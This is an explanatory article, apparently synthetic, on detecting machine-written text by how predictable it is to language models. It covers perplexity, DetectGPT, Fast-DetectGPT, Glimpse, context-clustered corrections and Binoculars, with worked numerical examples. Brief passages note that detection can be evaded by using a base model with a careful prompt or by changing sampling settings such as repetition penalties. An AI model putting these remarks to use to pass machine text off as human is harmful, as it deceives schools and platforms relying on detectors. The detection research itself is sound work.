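# Detecting model-generated content by testing how easily a model reconstructs it

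## How a language model scores a text, and how detectors are graded

Detection by reconstruction is a family of methods for telling machine-made text and images from human-made ones. The methods are based on the premise that a generative model's output tends to be unusually easy for a similar model to predict, restore after damage, or regenerate. Schools, online platforms and companies that collect training data have an interest in such a test. For text, most versions start from the probabilities that a language model gives to words.

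A language model takes the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program feeds it through the model and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually follows.

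### Four measures from one sentence

Suppose a toy model scores the sentence "The dog ate the violin" and assigns probability to only three or four candidates at each step. In the table, surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

| Text so far | Predicted next token | Actual token | Probability | Surprise | Rank | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | cat 0.50, dog 0.30, man 0.20 | dog | 0.30 | 1.204 | 2 | 1.03 |
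| The dog | barked 0.60, ate 0.30, slept 0.10 | ate | 0.30 | 1.204 | 2 | 0.90 |
| The dog ate | the 0.80, my 0.15, grass 0.05 | the | 0.80 | 0.223 | 1 | 0.61 |
| The dog ate the | food 0.60, bone 0.25, cake 0.10, violin 0.05 | violin | 0.05 | 2.996 | 4 | 1.03 |

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the four probabilities, here −5.63. This sum falls with every added token, so detectors usually divide it by the number of tokens, which gives −1.41. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, here 4.08. A text in which every token had a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of exactly 4.

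A token's rank is its place in the model's list of possible tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The average rank here is 2.25. Many detectors average the logarithms of the ranks instead, so that one very rare word does not dominate the average.

Entropy is the average surprise at a position, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. At the last position it is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 3.00, or 1.03, and the average over the sentence is 0.89. If the sentence had ended in "food", its perplexity would drop to 2.19 and its average rank to 1.5, but its entropy would stay at 0.89, because entropy depends only on the words before each position. Recent work such as *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) still uses all of these measures as baselines.

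Very short texts distort the averages because the first few tokens have almost no context and so score as surprising, whoever wrote them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports a one-word machine-written story, "Silence", that scored 6.2 per token for this reason.

### Why machine text tends to be predictable

A program that drew from the toy model's full list would write "violin" one time in twenty. Operators usually adjust the list first, and three methods are common. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. At t = 0.5, "food" rises from 60% to 83% and "violin" falls from 5% to 0.6%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 leaves "food" at 71% and "bone" at 29% after rescaling. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least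 p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "food", "bone" and "cake" and drops "violin".

These settings matter a great deal to a detector. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated passages with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, and measured their perplexity under the same model. Human web text scored 12.38. Always taking the most probable token gave 1.50 and very repetitive text. Top-k sampling with k = 40 gave 6.88, and adding a temperature of 0.7 lowered that to 3.48. Draws from the full distribution scored 22.73, making them more surprising than human text, while top-p sampling at 0.95 came close to the human figure at 13.13. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the high score for full sampling to the tail of the distribution. Each token in the tail is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them, and one strange draw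 creates a strange context for the next. They conjecture that human text stays away from the most probable wording because writers avoid stating the obvious.

Much of the predictability of a model's output comes from truncation, and more comes from later training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on example answers and, usually, on human preferences between answers. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next-token choices, which is the exponential of the average entropy. Tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

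Part of the cause is mathematical. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimum of standard preference training gives that answer a probability proportional to

π_ref × p^(1/β),

where π_ref is its probability under the model before preference training and β is the penalty for moving away from that model, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two otherwise equally likely answers and β is 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the tuned model gives the favourite 99.9999% of the time. The same holds for trivial preferences. At β = 0.01, a lean of 52 to 48 between two synonyms turns into odds of about 3,000 to 1.

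Raters' preferences may have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers that base models assign higher likelihood, even when the answers are equally correct. But its own experiments show that fine-tuning on example answers can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

A detector often has to score a text with an unrelated model, so it matters whether tuning makes writing more predictable to other models or only to the model that wrote it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with short stories from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, scoring each family's stories with the other family's base model. Stories from the tuned OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than those from their base model, and the drop for Zephyr was 24 to 25%. Some of the added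 predictability does not transfer between models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number when offered a choice, found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models it measured, but the number chosen most often differed from model to model.

### The likelihood threshold

The oldest detector for large language models computes a text's average log-likelihood or average rank and labels the text machine-made if it is predictable enough. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) stated the hypothesis behind it in *GLTR*: generators oversample a limited, high-confidence part of natural language, while people also use words from outside that part, even where the next word seems nearly certain.

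The GLTR tool coloured each word green if it ranked in the model's top 10 predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Human writing showed far more red and purple than generated text. In a study with 35 students, the colours raised the share of correct judgements from 54% to 72%.

In the simplest setting, called white-box, the detector has access to the probabilities of the source model, the one suspected of writing the text. It does not need the model's weights. In the black-box setting, the detector lacks those probabilities and must score the text with a surrogate, another model that stands in for the source. Gehrmann and colleagues expected their method to work with a surrogate too, and there is support for this. In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) used the unrelated GPT-J to score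 text from Llama 2, a Meta model. Human writers still chose tokens from GPT-J's low-probability tail more often than Llama 2 did, though the gap was small for news.

Watermarking plants a statistical pattern in the text during generation, so it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the source model. Trained classifiers and likelihood thresholds don't need this cooperation. Classifiers learn from labelled human and machine texts and tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, whereas a likelihood threshold is zero-shot, meaning it uses an existing model without further training.

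### Grading a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and by convention a higher score means the text is more machine-like, so perplexity and rank are negated. The most common grade for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random machine-made text scores above a random human-made one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold for calling a text machine-made.

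Anyone who uses a detector does have to draw a line, and then two other numbers matter. The false positive rate is the share of human texts above the line. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts above it, and it means little unless the false positive rate stands beside it. Take an invented detector that has scored 100 human and 100 machine texts from 0 to 10:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | False positive rate with the line at the bottom of this band | True positive rate |
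| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 4 | 1% | 4% |
| 8 to 9 | 4 | 6 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 to 8 | 3 | 75 | 8% | 85% |
| 4 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 20% | 97% |
| 0 to 4 | 80 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Its AUROC is 0.91, counting ties within a band as half. Most machine texts score above most human texts, but a few human texts score very high. A user who can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred human texts must therefore set the threshold above nearly all the machine texts, and the detector then catches only 4% of them.

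In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) report a measure that had an AUROC of 0.80 on student essays but caught only 4% of the machine-written ones at a 1% false positive rate. They argue that AUROC is a poor guide wherever a false alarm does serious harm, and they grade their own detector at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low requires a very large test set. One of theirs had 2,500 human news articles, and 0.01% of 2,500 is less than one article, so in practice the threshold allowed no false positives in that set.

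A detector's threshold can be set by scoring a separate sample of human texts and choosing the value that only a tolerated share of them exceed, as *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) does. This guarantees the false positive rate only for texts like those in the sample. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a detector's threshold for 5% false positives on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others, where the rate went as high as 6.95%. That increase is small, but it could be larger for writers who are less like those in the sample.

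### How the likelihood threshold has fared

Early results were decent but uneven. Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of three machine and three human sources. A classifier that used only the average probability of a text's words reached an AUROC of 0.71, with a spread of 0.25 between test splits, while one that used the four rank bands reached 0.87 with much less spread. In OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a threshold on total probability was 83 to 85% accurate on top-k output, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs did better, at 93 to 97%.

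In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the simple measures on five source models, each scoring its own output. Average log-likelihood reached a mean AUROC of 0.83 on news, 0.82 on Wikipedia and 0.95 on stories, and log-rank did slightly better on all three. Entropy was nearly useless, at 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38, even after they reversed the direction that GLTR's hypothesis predicts. Top-p truncation raised the AUROC of log-likelihood on news to 0.92, as the account of sampling suggests.

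This result is odd because the untruncated texts came from the same setting in which Holtzman and colleagues had found machine text *more* surprising than human text. The choice of human texts may explain the difference. Holtzman and colleagues used pages held out from the web collection on which GPT-2 was trained, and GPT-2 should predict such pages well. A few very improbable passages can also raise average perplexity without changing a ranking much. Either way, the "human level" of predictability depends on which people wrote the text and which model scores it.

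Likelihood scoring worked best on text from early ChatGPT. In Hans and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT stories, news and essays, perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open instruction-tuned model, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and caught 88 to 94% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. By November 2026, most of that accuracy was gone. Tang and colleagues scored three recent benchmarks with Falcon-7B, the base version of that model, and average log-likelihood had AUROCs of 0.43, 0.56 and 0.76. It caught between 9 and 15% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. Some of the drop may come from the change of scoring model.

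An AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, and the score varied widely by source model. It was 0.03 for text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, which means that nearly every machine text looked less predictable than nearly every human one. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.78. Reversing the detector's sign would not fix this, because the right sign depends on the source model, which is unknown. Sampling can cause a similar reversal. Luo and colleagues found that machine text can fluctuate more than human text above a temperature of about 1.2. An unusual prompt can also make an answer look surprising to a scoring model that isn't given the prompt.

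The probabilities are still useful. In the same tests, a new detector by Tang and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.95, also using only Falcon-7B. It measures how much each token's probability increases when the model is given all the preceding text rather than only the token just before it, then subtracts the gain expected under the model's own predictions.

### Three meanings of "easy to reconstruct"

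A likelihood threshold tests whether each token is predictable from the tokens before it, which is the most literal sense of reconstruction. This makes the detector sensitive to subject matter, because perplexity is lower for dull topics and higher for odd ones, whoever wrote the text.

A detector can instead test whether a text is more probable than close variants of it. "The dog ate the violin" is improbable, but so are "The dog chewed the violin" and "The hound ate the violin". If the original is more probable than most such variants, its wording sits on a local peak of the model's probabilities, even if its content is unlikely. DetectGPT and its successor Fast-DetectGPT measure this property, called curvature.

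A third test is to disturb the text and see whether a model restores it. Disrupt-and-Recover, for example, shuffles the tokens within short chunks, asks a model to recover the passage, and compares the result with the original in meaning and word order. This requires only the model's written answer, not its probabilities, so it also works with a model available only through a chat window.

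## DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT: comparing a text with its near alternatives

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the influence of subject matter by comparing a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. An unusual subject makes the passage and its rewordings all less probable, so comparing them largely cancels out the subject's effect. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesized that rewording a model's own text usually makes it less probable under that model, while rewording human text can raise or lower its probability.

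### How DetectGPT scores a passage

The program first blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the passage's words are gone. T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, then writes new words into the blanks. Repeating this gives about 100 variants that mostly keep the original meaning. The source model computes the log-likelihood of the original and of every variant, and the score is the difference between the original and the average variant:

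d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

In this formula, x is the passage, p is its probability under the source model, x̃ is a variant, and E is the average over variants. If a passage has a log-likelihood of −300 and its variants average −312, the difference is 12. The finished detector also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the variants' log-likelihoods, which raised AUROC by about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 4, the passage scores 3.

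The variants have to be plausible text, because replacing words at random would make any passage less probable, whoever wrote it. Detection worked poorly with random replacements. Larger versions of T5 gave better results, and accuracy kept improving up to 100 variants.

On news text from five open models, each scoring its own output, DetectGPT had a mean AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for log-rank, the best earlier measure. The corresponding scores were 0.92 and 0.87 on Wikipedia text, and 0.97 and 0.96 on stories. On text from the largest model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT scored 0.95 for news, against 0.81 for the best earlier method, but only 0.79 for Wikipedia text. Trained classifiers did about as well as DetectGPT on English news but worse on biomedical answers, and they failed on German. These 2023 results come from favourable conditions, and accuracy already fell when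 a surrogate model did the scoring.

### Why the difference measures curvature

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. Take f(x) = −x², a hill with its peak at zero, whose second derivative is −2 everywhere. The height is 0 at the peak and −1 one step to either side, so the peak is 1 higher than the average of its neighbours. That difference is minus half the second derivative. It is the same on the hillside. At x = 3 the height is −9, and the neighbours' heights of −4 and −16 average −10, so the difference is again 1. Averaging the steps in both directions cancels the slope, so the difference depends only on the curvature.

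A passage can change in many directions, so the second derivative becomes a matrix H, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of directions. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along all the axes. Hutchinson's trace estimator approximates this sum without computing the matrix. It uses a random vector z whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product zᵀHz is the sum of all terms H_ij z_i z_j. The average of z_i z_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of zᵀHz is the trace.

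Mitchell and colleagues approximate zᵀHz from three heights, as f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x), where f is now log p. If z and −z are equally likely, the first two terms have the same average, and rearranging gives

−½ tr(H) ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)].

The right-hand side is DetectGPT's difference, provided that each variant counts as a small random step away from the passage.

The derivation depends heavily on that proviso. Words have no coordinates, so Mitchell and colleagues treat the passage as a point in a space of meanings and T5's refills as random steps within it. These steps may not be small, and each may not be as likely as its opposite. The derivation is therefore best read as an interpretation of the score. The better results with larger T5 models give this interpretation some support, since a larger model should represent the space of meanings more faithfully.

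Mitchell and colleagues also give a less geometric interpretation. If a model consistently assigns its own wording a higher probability than equally good rewordings, it has an arbitrary bias towards particular phrasings, which works like an unintended watermark.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Changing one word changes the context for every later word, so DetectGPT has to run the scoring model again for each variant. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the passage fixed and drawing an alternative at each position from the model's predictions given the original preceding tokens. In "The dog ate the violin", for example, the alternatives to "dog" are "cat" and "man", and the alternatives to "violin" are "food", "bone" and "cake". Even if the method draws "cat" in place of "dog", the predictions for the last word are still based on "The dog ate the". One run of the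 model over the passage (a single forward pass) therefore gives every distribution the method needs.

The score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood over all the alternatives. Bao and colleagues' default was 10,000 random draws, but the draws are unnecessary. Because the positions are independent, μ is a sum over positions of

Σ p(v) log p(v),

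with v running over the vocabulary. This expression is minus the entropy at that position. Subtracting μ therefore adds the entropy, and the numerator is simply the passage's log-likelihood plus its total entropy. The variance σ² is also a sum over positions, with each term equal to Σ p(v)(log p(v))² minus the square of the expression above.

Under the toy model of the previous section, "The dog ate the violin" has a log-likelihood of −5.63 and a total entropy of 3.57. The numerator is −2.05 (calculated from unrounded values), σ is 1.28, and the score is −1.6. Ending the sentence with "food" instead raises the score to 0.3.

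Neither half of the numerator does well alone. In Bao and colleagues' white-box tests on the same five models, log-likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.868 and entropy 0.505, about chance. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.9887 in the same tests, and DetectGPT 0.9554. Entropy helps because it gives each token its own baseline, so a rare word lowers the score less where the model's prediction was more uncertain. On ChatGPT's news articles, adding the entropy cut the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63.

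Fast-DetectGPT improved speed more than accuracy. DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) to score the news text from all five models, while Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds, about 340 times faster.

The two papers use opposite signs for curvature. A peak has a negative second derivative, so Mitchell and colleagues say machine text lies in regions of negative curvature. Bao and colleagues call the same property positive curvature, but both detectors give machine text the higher score.

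### A worked example

Suppose a passage has 20 positions, and at each one the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate tokens. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609. Their weighted average is −1.030, so the entropy is 1.030 at each position and 20.59 in total. The variance of the log probability is 0.133 per position, so the standard deviation σ for the whole passage is √(20 × 0.133), or 1.63.

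| How the source picks tokens | Expected log-likelihood | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the top token | −13.86 | 4.1 |
| Only the top two, rescaled | −17.69 | 1.8 |
| Temperature 0.8 | −19.94 | 0.4 |
| In proportion to the probabilities | −20.59 | 0 |
| Always the third token | −32.19 | −7.1 |

A source that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities on average picks the first token ten times, the second six times and the third four times. The log-likelihood and entropy of a passage with these counts sum to zero.

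The expected score also depends on length. Quadrupling the number of positions multiplies the numerator by four but σ only by two, so the expected score doubles. Text sampled at a temperature of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.4 at 20 tokens, which makes it almost undetectable, and 4 at 2,000 tokens.

### Where the signal comes from

The zero in this example doesn't depend on the three probabilities. Let p be the scoring model's distribution at some position and r the distribution from which the actual writer, human or machine, picks the token. The average contribution to the numerator is

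Σ r(v) log p(v) − Σ p(v) log p(v) = H(p) − H(r) − KL(r‖p).

H is entropy. KL(r‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p predicts tokens from r. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Tang and colleagues derive a similar identity for their own detector.

If the scoring model wrote the text at temperature 1 and without truncation, then r equals p at every position and the expected numerator is zero. This holds for any topic and prompt, as long as the scoring model also receives the prompt. The scores of such texts have a standard deviation of about 1, so about one passage in 700 would score above 3.

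Human text also has an expected score of zero if the scoring model's probabilities match how often people pick each token in each context. In that case, r equals p for human writers too, and the score can't distinguish their text from the model's. This limit would hold even if the detector had perfect access to the source model.

Machine text scores clearly above zero only if its source is less varied than the scoring model predicts, and by more than the mismatch between the two. Low temperature, truncation and instruction tuning can all reduce variety enough to do this. A source that differs from the scoring model but has the same entropy scores below zero. Mismatch can still help a detector if people write in ways that the scoring model predicts poorly. Human scores can then fall below zero, so an unmodified sample from the scoring model, which scores about zero, looks machine-made by comparison.

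The exact argument does not apply to DetectGPT because its alternatives come from T5 rather than the scoring model. T5's refills may be less probable than the original on average, even when the original is a pure sample.

### Checking the published scores

Bao and colleagues report that machine text typically scores about 3 and human text about 0. The human score is what a calibrated model would give, but the machine score needs explaining. It would be easy to explain for ChatGPT and GPT-4, since both are instruction-tuned and Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8. However, the score of 3 comes from open models continuing news articles, in an experiment that followed DetectGPT's design. Mitchell and colleagues describe their samples as draws from the raw distribution at temperature 1. If that were right, the white-box scores should centre on zero.

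In *DMAP*, Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026) found the likely reason. The popular Hugging Face software library used top-k sampling with k = 50 by default at the time of these experiments, so researchers who thought they were sampling from the full distribution were often sampling from only the 50 most probable tokens. Kempton and colleagues report this error in most of the leading papers on zero-shot detection, including DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT.

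The tool divides a line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each of the model's candidate tokens, starting with the most probable. Each interval is as wide as its token's probability. In the worked example, the first token occupies 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8 and the third 0.8 to 1. For each token in a text, the tool picks a random point within that token's interval. In a pure sample, each token is chosen with a probability equal to its interval's width, so the points spread evenly along the line. Truncation leaves too few points near 1, and a standard chi-squared test can measure the shortfall.

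Bao and colleagues' figures fit this account. The AUROC of plain log-likelihood was 0.868 on the supposedly untruncated text, 0.895 at k = 40 and 0.923 at k = 30. These look like a single series, with the first text sampled at k = 50. A little truncation is enough to produce a score of 3, because on a 200-token passage that score corresponds to an average excess of only 0.21 standard deviations per token, and truncation removes the tokens with the most extreme log-probabilities.

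The error also helps explain why Mitchell and colleagues' likelihood results contradicted those of Holtzman and colleagues. Hidden truncation is a simpler explanation than a difference between the human texts the two groups used.

When Kempton and colleagues repeated the tests with truncation really off, detection failed. These are their AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT on text from three base models:

| Source model | News, k = 50 | News, no truncation | Stories, k = 50 | Stories, no truncation |
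| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Kempton and colleagues tested three detectors, including DetectGPT, on three kinds of text from these models. All 27 results without truncation were below 0.5. The scoring models were surrogates, so these results don't test the white-box prediction of zero, but they do fit the prediction that mismatch pushes pure samples below zero. Kempton and colleagues give only histograms for the white-box case, where they judge the curvature effect to be much weaker than earlier papers reported.

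Their histograms also suggest why human text scores near zero even though no model predicts human writing perfectly. When a small model scored human text, the text tended towards improbable tokens overall but contained fewer tokens from the bottom 5% of the distribution than the model predicted. These two differences push the score in opposite directions.

The signal in most of the text people encounter seems to come from tuning. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.87 on text from the original GPT-3, a base model, and 0.96 on text from ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens. Kempton and colleagues saw the same tendency in text from ChatGPT and the tuned version of Mistral, but not in text from Mistral's base model. Someone who wants to avoid detection could therefore use a base model with a careful prompt.

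Other sampling settings can also erase the signal. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 combinations of settings and found that changing the repetition penalty alone lowered detectors' AUROC from near-perfect to near zero. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which moves r away from p without making the text more predictable.

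### Glimpse: scoring with a proprietary model

Mismatch between the scoring model and the source model lowers the scores of machine text, so a scoring model close to the source should help. But the sources that matter most are often commercial models, whose APIs don't release full probability distributions. At best, an API returns the probability of each token in a submitted text and of the few most probable candidates at each position, which is enough to compute log-likelihood but not entropy or σ.

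*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the remaining token probabilities. Entropy and variance depend only on the list of probabilities, so the method can spread the leftover probability over the lower ranks without identifying the tokens there. The simplest version assumes that each probability after the last known one is a fixed fraction λ of the one before, and sets λ so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

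Suppose the three known probabilities are 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for the tail. Then 0.11 × λ/(1 − λ) = 0.28, so λ is 0.72 and the next probabilities are 0.079, 0.057 and so on. The estimated entropy is 1.90, and half of it comes from the unknown tail, so a detector that ignored the tail would badly underestimate the entropy. An error in the assumed shape of the tail shifts the score of every text. Two other versions use a Zipfian curve, which falls more slowly at high ranks, and a small neural network trained to predict the tail.

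With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT plus Glimpse reached an average AUROC of about 0.95 on text from five commercial models of 2023 and 2024, with a range from 0.92 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for ChatGPT. The average was about halfway between the score with an open scoring model and a perfect score. Four of the five source models were not GPT-3.5, so the average is better evidence that a stronger scoring model helps than that the latest models can detect their own output, which is what Bao and colleagues conclude.

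### Averaging over unlike contexts

Fast-DetectGPT does much worse on text from newer models. In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.96 for GPT-3.5, 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4. They attribute the decline to developers reducing the overconfidence that tuning creates, which is the main source of the signal. Their scoring model, OPT-125M, has only 125 million parameters, which may exaggerate the decline. But Tang and colleagues used a pair of Falcon models with 7 billion parameters each, and Fast-DetectGPT still had AUROCs of only 0.47 and 0.69 on two recent benchmarks, though it reached 0.91 on a third.

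Kempton and colleagues argue that much of the signal is still present in individual tokens and that detectors lose it by averaging. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Context | Share of human tokens | Human log-likelihood | Share of machine tokens | Machine log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to predict | 60% | −1.5 | 40% | −1.0 |
| Hard to predict | 40% | −4.0 | 60% | −3.5 |
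| All | 100% | −2.5 | 100% | −2.5 |

The machine's tokens are more probable in both contexts, but the averages are identical because the machine text contains more of the hard context. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference found within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Kempton and colleagues use the term loosely, to include cases where the difference between human and machine text changes direction from one context to another.

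To find such contexts in real text, the researchers used the scoring model's hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer just before it predicts a token. Similar contexts produce similar hidden states, which the researchers sorted into 50 clusters. Over all clusters, the average log-likelihood was −3.05 for GPT-5.4's tokens and −3.22 for human tokens. The gap was much bigger in the largest cluster, where the averages were −1.18 and −1.78. In another large cluster, human tokens had the higher average, at −4.13 compared with −4.65 for GPT-5.4. The two kinds of text were also distributed differently across the clusters, and in one of the ten largest, 86.5% of the tokens came from GPT-5.4.

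The entropy term in Fast-DetectGPT partly solves this problem by adjusting for how predictable each context is to the scoring model. It can't adjust for how far human text and a particular source model's text depart from that level of predictability, and the size of this departure also varies with context.

The proposed correction learns those departures. For each token it takes the ordinary score g, such as the log-likelihood, and a summary Z of the context. Z holds 25 numbers that compress the hidden state and the five highest next-token probabilities. One small network, trained on human text, predicts the distribution of g given Z. Another does the same for text from the generator in question. The corrected score is

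Σ log [P(g | Z, machine) / P(g | Z, human)],

summed over the tokens. A token counts as evidence only to the extent that its score is more typical of one source than of the other in that kind of context.

The table below shows the results for the first 200 tokens of GPT-5.4 texts. DMAP here is a detector built on the tool described above, and the Fast-DetectGPT row uses a version that averages token scores without dividing by σ.

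| Token score | AUROC before | AUROC after | True positive rate at 1% false positives, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 0.56 | 0.92 | 6% | 33% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.63 | 0.85 | 8% | 19% |
| DMAP | 0.69 | 0.94 | 7% | 55% |

The correction improved AUROC in all 30 combinations of score and data that Kempton and colleagues tried. With it, plain log-likelihood overtook Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that the learned correction makes the entropy term unnecessary.

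The corrected detectors are no longer zero-shot because they need labelled text from each generator, and some of the gain may come from that training rather than from undoing the paradox. DALD, an earlier method that fine-tunes the scoring model to imitate a target generator, reached 0.89 on GPT-5.4 and beat corrected DMAP on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.96 to 0.94. But the uncorrected DMAP detector also learns from labelled text and got only 0.69, so labels without context don't explain the improvement.

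Performance also drops on subject areas outside the training data. When the researchers held out one subject area at a time, corrected DMAP's AUROC on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.95 to 0.84, and its true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 47% to 17%. When they pooled three generators, its AUROC was 0.90 and it detected 23% of machine texts at 1% false positives.

### Variation in surprise

The corrected score adds up evidence from each token as if the tokens were independent, but they are not. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) found that tokens close to each other have similar detection scores, and that scores vary widely at the start of a text before settling. It found both patterns in essays, news and Chinese text. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proves a limit on how much the score can change from one token to the next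 in a transformer, the standard design for language models. It also reports that scores change less smoothly between tokens early in a text.

The σ in a Fast-DetectGPT score is correct for text sampled purely from the scoring model, where departures from expectation at different positions are uncorrelated. In human text, a run of unusual wording can make many neighbouring tokens depart from expectation in the same direction. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean a one-in-700 chance of a false alarm, and the threshold has to be set using real human texts.

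Averaging the token scores discards their order, which may also carry evidence. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* uses the similarity of neighbouring scores to correct each token's score before combining the scores. Other detectors compare the first half of a text with the second, or apply spectral analysis, which separates slow changes in surprise from fast ones. Lastde++, from 2025, measures how token statistics vary across positions and over longer and shorter stretches of text.

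The benefit so far depends on the benchmark. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, Lastde++ had an AUROC of 0.69 on the first benchmark, compared with 0.47 for Fast-DetectGPT, and 0.94 on the third, compared with 0.91. On the second, Lastde++ scored slightly lower than Fast-DetectGPT, 0.68 to 0.69, and at a 5% false positive rate it caught 12% of machine texts, compared with 16%.

Tang and colleagues' own detector did better than both on all three. Like Fast-DetectGPT, it depends on subtracting the value expected under the scoring model, and removing that step lowered its AUROC by 33 to 36 points.

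## Binoculars: comparing one model's surprise with another's

A detector usually sees a text without the prompt that produced it, which can make machine text look human. Hans and colleagues give the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer, about a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" who studies black holes, is unsurprising given the prompt but very surprising without it, and a likelihood threshold classifies surprising text as human-written. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem and designed their 2024 detector, Binoculars, to solve it.

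The passage had an average surprise of 2.20 per token under a Falcon model, which the Binoculars paper describes as well above the mean for both human and machine text. DetectGPT gave it 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and so labelled it human. Binoculars gave it 0.73. Unlike the other scores described so far, a low Binoculars score indicates machine text. The threshold is 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled the passage as machine-generated.

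### Cross-perplexity and the ratio

Binoculars needs two models that divide text into the same tokens. The standard pair is Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Write p for the base model's probabilities and q for the tuned model's. Over a text of L tokens, the method computes two averages:

observed surprise = −(1/L) Σ log q(x_i)

expected surprise = −(1/L) Σ Σ p(v) log q(v)

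The first is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the tuned model. The second sums over positions and, at each position, over every token v in the vocabulary. It is the surprise the tuned model would register on average if the base model chose each token, and it is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. The Binoculars score is the observed surprise divided by the expected surprise. (Their general description swaps the two models' roles in places. The roles given here are those in the version they tested.)

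Take an invented text, "The capybara studied stars", and score its last two words:

| Text so far | Base model | Tuned model | Actual token | Observed surprise | Expected surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capybara | swam 0.5, slept 0.3, studied 0.2 | swam 0.4, slept 0.2, studied 0.4 | studied | 0.916 | 1.124 |
| The capybara studied | stars 0.4, plants 0.3, law 0.3 | stars 0.6, plants 0.2, law 0.2 | stars | 0.511 | 1.170 |

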